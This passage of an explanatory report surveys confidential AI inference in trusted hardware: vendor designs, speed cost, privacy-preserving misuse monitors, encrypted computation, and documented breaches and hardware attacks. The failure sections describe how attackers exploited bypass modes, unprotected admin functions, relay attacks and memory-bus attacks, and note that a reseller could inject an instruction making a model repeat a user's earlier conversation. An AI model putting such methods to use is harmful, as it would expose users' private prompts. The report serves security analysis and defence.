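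Google's Private AI Compute gives some functions on Pixel phones access to larger Gemini models. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* lists the suggestion tool Magic Cue and the Recorder app among these functions. The servers' main processors use an AMD-based TEE, according to The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The models run on Google's own AI chips, TPUs, whose protection Google describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". The servers attest to each other before exchanging data, and Google says that administrators can't access the programs running on them.

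Outsiders can verify less of Google's system than of Apple's. An outside auditor reviewed the initial design, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source alternative, criticises Google for keeping the source code closed and offering no compiled program for inspection. The auditor's review may satisfy users who trust Google's engineers, but it adds little for them if they would already have trusted Google's privacy policy.

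### Services for businesses

None of the three systems is a general service that the hospital could use for its personnel work, but Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells one. On 16 September 2026 it added confidential computing, at no extra charge, to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate copy of Cohere's models. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the system combines Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia cards, both running in protected mode. When the machine starts, Intel's verification service compares it with an approved configuration.

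Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether anyone verifies the system for each request or only at startup. A report that arrives with the answer comes too late to stop a client from sending the prompt to the wrong machine, though it can prove what happened. Phala, a smaller provider, has the client check a fresh attestation before it sends anything. Phala's *Private Inference* also describes a signed receipt for every answer, which an auditor can examine later. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs its models. Until it does, customers can match the software's fingerprint but can't read the code.

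OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside isolated hardware, and that outsiders can verify its security. OpenAI is adding hardware for a wider release but has given no date. It hasn't published a price either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). If the test succeeds, customers would get confidential access to OpenAI's strongest models, which Cohere cannot offer.

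Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs is a design and a list of risks, not a service.

| Design | Who can verify what | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Devices check servers against a public log; researchers can inspect released software | In service for Apple's AI functions |
| Meta Private Processing | The app checks the TEE; Meta promised researchers the software image | In service in WhatsApp |
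| Google Private AI Compute | Servers check each other; an auditor reviewed the initial design | In service on Pixel phones |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Customers could check the software if the operator builds in that option | Design only |
| OpenAI Private Inference | OpenAI promises independent verification | Alpha test with a few customers |
| Cohere Model Vault | Customers get attestation reports; source code to follow | On sale |

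### How much speed does it cost?

The protection slows a large model only slightly. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom work for Phala, measured the H100 with and without it in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The slowdown was below 7% for most typical requests and approached zero for large models and long texts. Chrapek and colleagues found a slowdown of 4% to 8% in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which also shrank as the workload grew.

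The card calculates at its normal speed inside its own memory. The delay comes from encrypting data sent between the processor and the card. A large model needs more calculation time for each piece of text transferred, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time.

If the Norhaven letter normally took five seconds, a 7% delay would add about a third of a second. The vendor would notice the slowdown more than the officer would, because if each card did 8% less work, the vendor would need about 109 cards to do the work of 100. Nvidia says its Blackwell cards run at nearly the same speed with protection as without it.

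### Who watches for misuse?

A vendor that can't read prompts also can't read those of a customer planning a cyberattack. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention because of attacks spread over many requests, and a TEE that deletes each prompt would hide those attacks too.

The usual proposal is to have software do the monitoring and limit what it reports. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works this way, reporting only the type and severity of a suspected problem. The company has since published a white paper on it. OpenAI has also been developing a version in which it stores the prompts itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing can support such monitoring without routine access by staff.

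A narrow report leaks little even if the monitoring software is malicious. For example, if each alert gives one of 10 types of problem and one of 5 levels of severity, it has 50 possible values and can carry at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, which is less than one typed character normally takes up. But even one alert can reveal something sensitive, such as that a user has written about suicide.

Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. If the monitor wrongly flags a hospital's question about poisons as a threat, OpenAI's staff can't open the conversation to check, so the hospital must either accept the decision or send them the text. Updates conflict with verification because customers can check the monitor only if its code is public, and attackers can then study that code to find out what it misses.

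The designs also have exceptions. Images flagged as possible child abuse still go to human reviewers. Where OpenAI stores encrypted logs itself, it may retain other flagged content and a sample of requests for automated checks. Before sending patient scans, a hospital should therefore ask which data can leave the protected system and under what conditions.

### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation don't require trust in a chip maker, because no single machine on the vendor's side ever has the readable prompt.

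To see how multi-party computation works, suppose sick pay is 80% of Dr. Keller's €9,400 salary. Her client splits the salary at random into two shares, 6,150 and 3,250, and sends one to each of two servers. Each server calculates 80% of its share, giving 4,920 and 2,600, and the client adds the results to get the correct €7,520. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so that one share reveals nothing about the total. The salary stays private only if the two servers don't pool their shares.

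Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The client encrypts the salary and keeps the key. If the server adds or multiplies two encrypted numbers, the result decrypts to the sum or product of the originals. The server returns an encrypted answer that it can't read.

Language models are hard to run this way because they compare numbers and compute exponentials as well as adding and multiplying. With homomorphic encryption, the server has to approximate comparisons and exponentials with long chains of additions and multiplications. Each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and the server must regularly run a slow procedure to remove it. In multi-party computation, the servers have to exchange messages for nearly every comparison or exponential.

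Published timings for 2025 and 2026 are far from practical for a chatbot:

- *THOR* (2025) used homomorphic encryption to run BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, on 128 tokens of text. It took about ten minutes on one graphics card.
- *Cachemir* (2026) used homomorphic encryption with Llama 3, at 8 billion parameters, and needed just under 100 seconds for each token of the answer.
- *BumbleBee* (2025) combined homomorphic encryption with computation shared between client and vendor. Llama at 7 billion parameters took about 14 minutes per token on ordinary processors.

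At these speeds, a 400-token letter would take about 11 hours with *Cachemir* and nearly four days with *BumbleBee*, and both models are small enough to run on a good laptop. Some faster methods require changes to the model. *OpenPcc* mentions SPRINT, which adds noise to multi-party computation and requires the vendor to retrain the model before using it. Encrypted computing is already fast for a calculation as simple as sick pay, but the hospital's own payroll system can also do that quickly.

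## How has confidential inference failed in practice?

Computing on encrypted text is still too slow for a chatbot, so a hospital needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) if it wants a vendor's model to process a prompt the vendor can't read. By December 2026 several of these systems had failed, some in researchers' tests and some in attacks by criminals. A few of the researchers defeated the hardware itself, but the criminals exploited mistakes in the software and settings around it and didn't need to break the hardware.

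### Protection left switched off

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter removed three hosts in November 2026 and had still not named them by 1 December. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which sells only confidential inference. The traffic figures are consistent with this, as OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens daily and this traffic stopped after 11 November.

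The intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. That alone should not have made any prompts readable, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers test software without the full protection. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases of Phala's real traffic passing through software in such a mode.

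The officer in Norhaven would not notice the difference, because a letter from an unprotected server looks the same as one from a TEE. Only an attestation check by her client software could reveal it. But most of Phala's traffic came from OpenRouter, and a customer whose encrypted connection ends at a router normally can't check the host behind it and must rely on the router to do so.

### Bugs inside the protected machine

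NEAR AI, another host that sells confidential inference, had its TEE switched on when an attacker broke in between 6 and 8 November 2026. The attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models inside the TEE. SGLang has administrative functions that can run new code, so operators are supposed to protect them with a password. Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let the attacker's request through from outside.

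According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have observed requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users, as well as chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents that ran outside the TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had accessed stored chats or uploaded files from its older chat service.

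The attestation gave no warning, because the server really was running the published software, bug included.

The program that prepares Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers at startup unpacked downloaded files without checking where they would end up. Someone who controlled a server's startup configuration could therefore place files anywhere on it, with full administrator rights, before the normal protections were running. Apple paid $150,000 to the researcher who found the flaw, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

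The researcher used the flaw to redirect the server's telemetry, the logs and measurements it produces while running, to an outside machine. Apple normally lets only approved parts of that data leave a server. But the test took place on a virtual machine that Apple provides for security research, which runs the genuine software but handles no real users' requests. An attacker would also have needed control over the startup configuration, which an iPhone user doesn't have. The flaw would therefore have been more useful to an insider or an intruder in Apple's network than to a stranger.

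### Gaps around the encryption

Venice resells confidential inference that other companies host. Its customers encrypt their prompts for the TEE, and Venice forwards them without being able to read them. The TEE then encrypts the answer with a key that arrives with the request. In November 2026 the security researcher KTibow reported that this key is sent in an unencrypted section that Venice's server rewrites with every request.

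An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its server, could therefore substitute a different key and read the answer. For the Norhaven request, the answer alone would reveal that Dr. Keller is on sick leave. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could add an instruction to repeat the earlier conversation, which would put the original prompt, including the diagnosis, into the answer. The report established that this was possible but did not establish that anyone had done it.

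Phala had a different gap in June 2026. Some functions in the system that customers use to manage their protected machines let a user change a machine without checking who owned it. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker changed the startup script on roughly 100 customers' machines, so that each one copied its passwords and keys to the attacker's server when it restarted.

Phala says the TEE and its attestation system were unaffected, which is probably true. The startup script was an ordinary feature that ran inside the TEE with access to the decrypted secrets, and the attacker used it in place of the owner. The attack lasted about a day and ended after a customer noticed something odd. An AI coding assistant had helped write the faulty function, and neither Phala's tests nor its reviewers had caught the missing check.

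### Checks that miss something

Before Meta launched Private Processing in WhatsApp, the security company Trail of Bits examined the system and found 28 issues. Eight were of high severity and could have let an attacker get around the privacy protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, from April 2026, explains four of the problems:

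- **Settings outside the fingerprint.** The system loaded some configuration files after the hardware had computed the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to load a program that recorded messages, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Meta now accepts only harmless values.
- **False hardware descriptions.** When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the available devices. The fingerprint did not cover these tables, so a malicious host could have invented a device with access to the protected memory. Meta's new startup program verifies the tables.
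- **Unverified version numbers.** The client checked whether the chip's built-in software had the latest security fixes, but it relied on the version number that this software reported. Compromised software could have reported a false one. The client now takes the number from a certificate that AMD signs.
- **Reusable attestations.** An attestation contained no random number from the client. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have stolen its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from each connection.

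Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all minor, open and gave its reasons for each.

Trail of Bits blames mistakes in the implementation and doesn't think TEEs are unsound, but it expects other companies to make the same mistakes. There is some evidence for this prediction. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an article by a developer at Ritual, which builds a TEE network, describes a similar gap at Google Cloud, where Google publishes no signed reference values for its hardware tables, so customers can't tell whether the tables are the right ones.

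Meta's random number proves that an attestation is new, but not that it comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that this allows a relay attack, in which the client verifies a genuine server but its encrypted connection goes to a malicious machine that can read the prompt. The attacker must be between the client and the server, as a router or the vendor's own network already is.

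Designers try to prevent relay attacks by tying the attestation to the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tested seven ways of doing this and none worked. The weakness affects WhatsApp's system and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast. The internet standards body IETF is now adding formal verification (mathematical proof that a protocol has its intended properties) to its work on such connections.

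### Attacks on the hardware

The failures so far leave the chip itself intact. Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 defeat the chip's protection directly.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Equipment for under $1,000, physical access and control of the operating system | Extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and forge Intel attestations |
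| DDRop, September 2026 | A circuit board for under $200, brief physical access and control of the server's software | Read and change protected memory on Intel systems and forge their attestations |
| Mior, September 2026 | Control of the server's software | Read and change protected memory on AMD systems, or forge their attestations |

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix developed the TEE.fail attack (The Hacker News, 2025). They put a small device between a memory chip and its slot and recorded the encrypted data going past. Because the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address in the same way, the researchers could work out secret keys from repeated patterns in the data.

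Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes, while the Ritual developer says it takes about 15. With a stolen key, the researchers signed an attestation containing a nonsensical fingerprint, and Intel's standard check gave it the highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also use stolen attestation keys against the protection on Nvidia's graphics cards.

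Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix this weakness. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its TEE isn't designed to stop physical attacks, and Intel takes the same position. According to the Ritual developer, an update can't change how the chip encrypts memory, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware is in use.

While TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) interferes with it, using a purpose-built board that makes selected writes disappear. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't tell that it is out of date. For example, when the chip's trusted software tries to clear a table that controls who may use which part of the memory, DDRop can discard that write. The table then keeps whatever the attacker had put there before,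 which gives the attacker access to someone else's protected machine.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers used DDRop to read a protected machine's memory and to switch the machine into debug mode, then restored the original data to hide the change. They demonstrated both only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The team is publishing the board's design and the attack software, so others will be able to build the board without repeating the research.

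*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that is more worrying for anyone who distrusts the vendor, because it needs no device in the server. The attack misdirects the security processor during the setup of memory protection, so the setup appears to succeed but leaves important parts undone. Whoever controls the server's software, the party a TEE is supposed to keep out, can then read the protected memory. WhatsApp's system uses this AMD technology, but that doesn't show that anyone has used the attack there.

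### Where is the machine?

Large cloud companies make physical attacks difficult. The Ritual developer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An outsider with a $200 board would have trouble getting near a server there, and an employee who tried to use one would risk being seen.

However, the attacker could buy a different server with a genuine Intel chip, extract its signing key at home and produce attestations that pass the standard check. Google Cloud's Intel attestations contain no signature from Google showing that the machine is in one of its buildings, so a client could not tell from the attestation alone whether it came from Google's server or the attacker's. The attacker would still have to divert the hospital's prompts to the home server. That would be hard for an outsider but easy for a dishonest reseller, because the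 reseller already handles the prompts.

After TEE.fail, Phala (2025) acknowledged that attestation doesn't prove where a machine is or who can touch it. Clients can now check the processor that signed the attestation against Phala's list of approved processors in data centres it has verified. Intel has published a standard that lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Both measures make a home laboratory much less useful to an attacker, but they require the customer to trust the data centre's operator, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

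### What an observer can learn from the traffic

Even a flawless TEE leaves the account, the time and the size of each request visible. Most chat services also send the answer in small pieces as the model generates it, so the size and timing of each piece are visible too. If a service sent one word at a time, "Dear Dr. Keller" would appear as pieces of 4, 3 and 6 characters, each with a fixed amount added by the encryption.

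In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), the Microsoft researchers Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or trained software to recognise conversations on a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from the encrypted traffic of 28 language models. They assumed that an observer would see 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For many of the models, the software still picked out 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations without any false alarms.

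At those rates, an observer who watched 50 conversations about the topic would recognise between two and ten of them. That isn't enough to monitor everyone who discusses the topic, but the people identified would have little chance of denying that they had discussed it. The observer learns only the topic, not Dr. Keller's name.

McDonald and Bar Or tested ordinary encrypted chats, not confidential inference. But a TEE that streams its answers has the same weakness, and the vendor is better placed to observe the traffic than a stranger on the network because it also knows which account is in use.

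Services can add random padding, send several words together or mix in dummy data. Each of these made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The officer could also wait for the whole letter to arrive at once, which would hide the timing but not the total length.

### Would a TEE have stopped the other breaches?

Miller argues that a TEE, used properly, should have stopped the theft that Dragos uncovered. The argument is convincing for the largest breach, in which the thieves apparently copied requests as they arrived, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). If the customers' software had encrypted those requests so that only a TEE could decrypt them, the thieves would have stolen text they couldn't read.

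But TEEs are hard to use properly. Phala specialises in this technology and still ran a server in bypass mode. Miller points out that hosts offering TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, yet one of the three hosts OpenRouter removed was apparently among them. Three cases are too few to calculate a failure rate, but they suggest that a host with a TEE isn't necessarily more careful about the rest of its security.

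These systems have had few professional audits. In 2025, the company zkSecurity audited dstack, the software underneath both Phala's and NEAR AI's services. Miller knows of no other professional audit of the software these hosts use, and of no host whose bug bounty covers private inference. Trail of Bits found eight serious faults in WhatsApp's system, even though Meta can afford far more security engineers than a small host. The unaudited services probably have serious faults too.

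Volunteers do much of the checking instead, with mixed results. teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, has reviewed dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software since July. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. They missed the two things the attacker needed, the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. The warning had been public for about three months when the attacker got in. At Venice, volunteers have examined the faulty code in four reviews since March, including one by Miller, without noticing the problem.

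Publishing the code made it possible to find these flaws, but didn't ensure that anyone would find them in time. It also helps attackers, who can read the same code and need only one usable mistake.

The TEE may still have reduced the damage at NEAR AI. The intruder could have read confidential requests only as they were being processed, on one server on one day, whereas Together AI lost stored prompts from June and July. If the software in a TEE keeps no permanent logs, an intruder has no archive to copy, so the loss depends on how long the intrusion lasts.

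The seven kinds of vendor failure depend on different parts of the system:

| Vendor failure | Does a TEE stop it? |
|---|---|
| Outside breach | Yes, unless the intruder gets into the software inside the TEE or defeats the hardware |
| Insider access | Yes for staff who can only read logs; not reliably for staff who control the servers |
| Retention against policy | Yes, if the published code deletes prompts and the client checks that this code is running |
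| Forwarding to others | Yes, if the client refuses machines that lack the right attestation; relay attacks are a weak point |
| Secondary use | Yes, if the published code sends no copies out of the TEE |
| Legal compulsion | Yes for old prompts that nobody stored; less certainly for future ones |
| Changed terms | No, but new software has a new fingerprint, so the client can stop sending prompts |

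Novita mistakenly routed requests to MiniMax, whose security monitoring extracted web links from some of them and automatically opened a few, according to MiniMax's notice of 24 November. If a client had encrypted its prompt for a particular TEE, MiniMax could not have extracted any links from it. A TEE would not have protected the account details that NEAR AI lost, because those were never inside it.

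Critics of confidential AI think the vendor is the hardest party to protect against. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* describes confidential cloud computing as unreliable protection, particularly against a company as powerful as Meta, and recommends running the model on equipment the user controls. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, are likewise less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device.

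The evidence supports their claims about what a determined vendor could do. The vendor controls the servers' software, which is all that Mior requires, and can physically open the machines. Several of the faults in WhatsApp's system were useful mainly to someone inside Meta. But when a vendor keeps ordinary logs, its staff can read a prompt by opening a file, perhaps without breaking any rule. To read the same prompt in a TEE, they would have to attack their employer's system, and a colleague might report them. Most of the failures that exposed prompts in 2026 came from carelessness, theft or undisclosed logging, and a working TEE makes it harder for any of these to expose prompts.

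Governments can order a vendor to do something it would never risk on its own. The Ritual developer warns that a secret order could make a cloud company alter the systems around a TEE, and that another could make the chip maker hand over its keys, though the developer admits the second part is speculative. Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing before moving to Apple, defends the more modest aim of "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". By that standard, a TEE would probably protect the Norhaven letter from a publisher's lawyers who want 20 million old chats. It would be less dependable against an intelligence service that wants one hospital's future prompts and can pressure both the cloud company and the chip maker.
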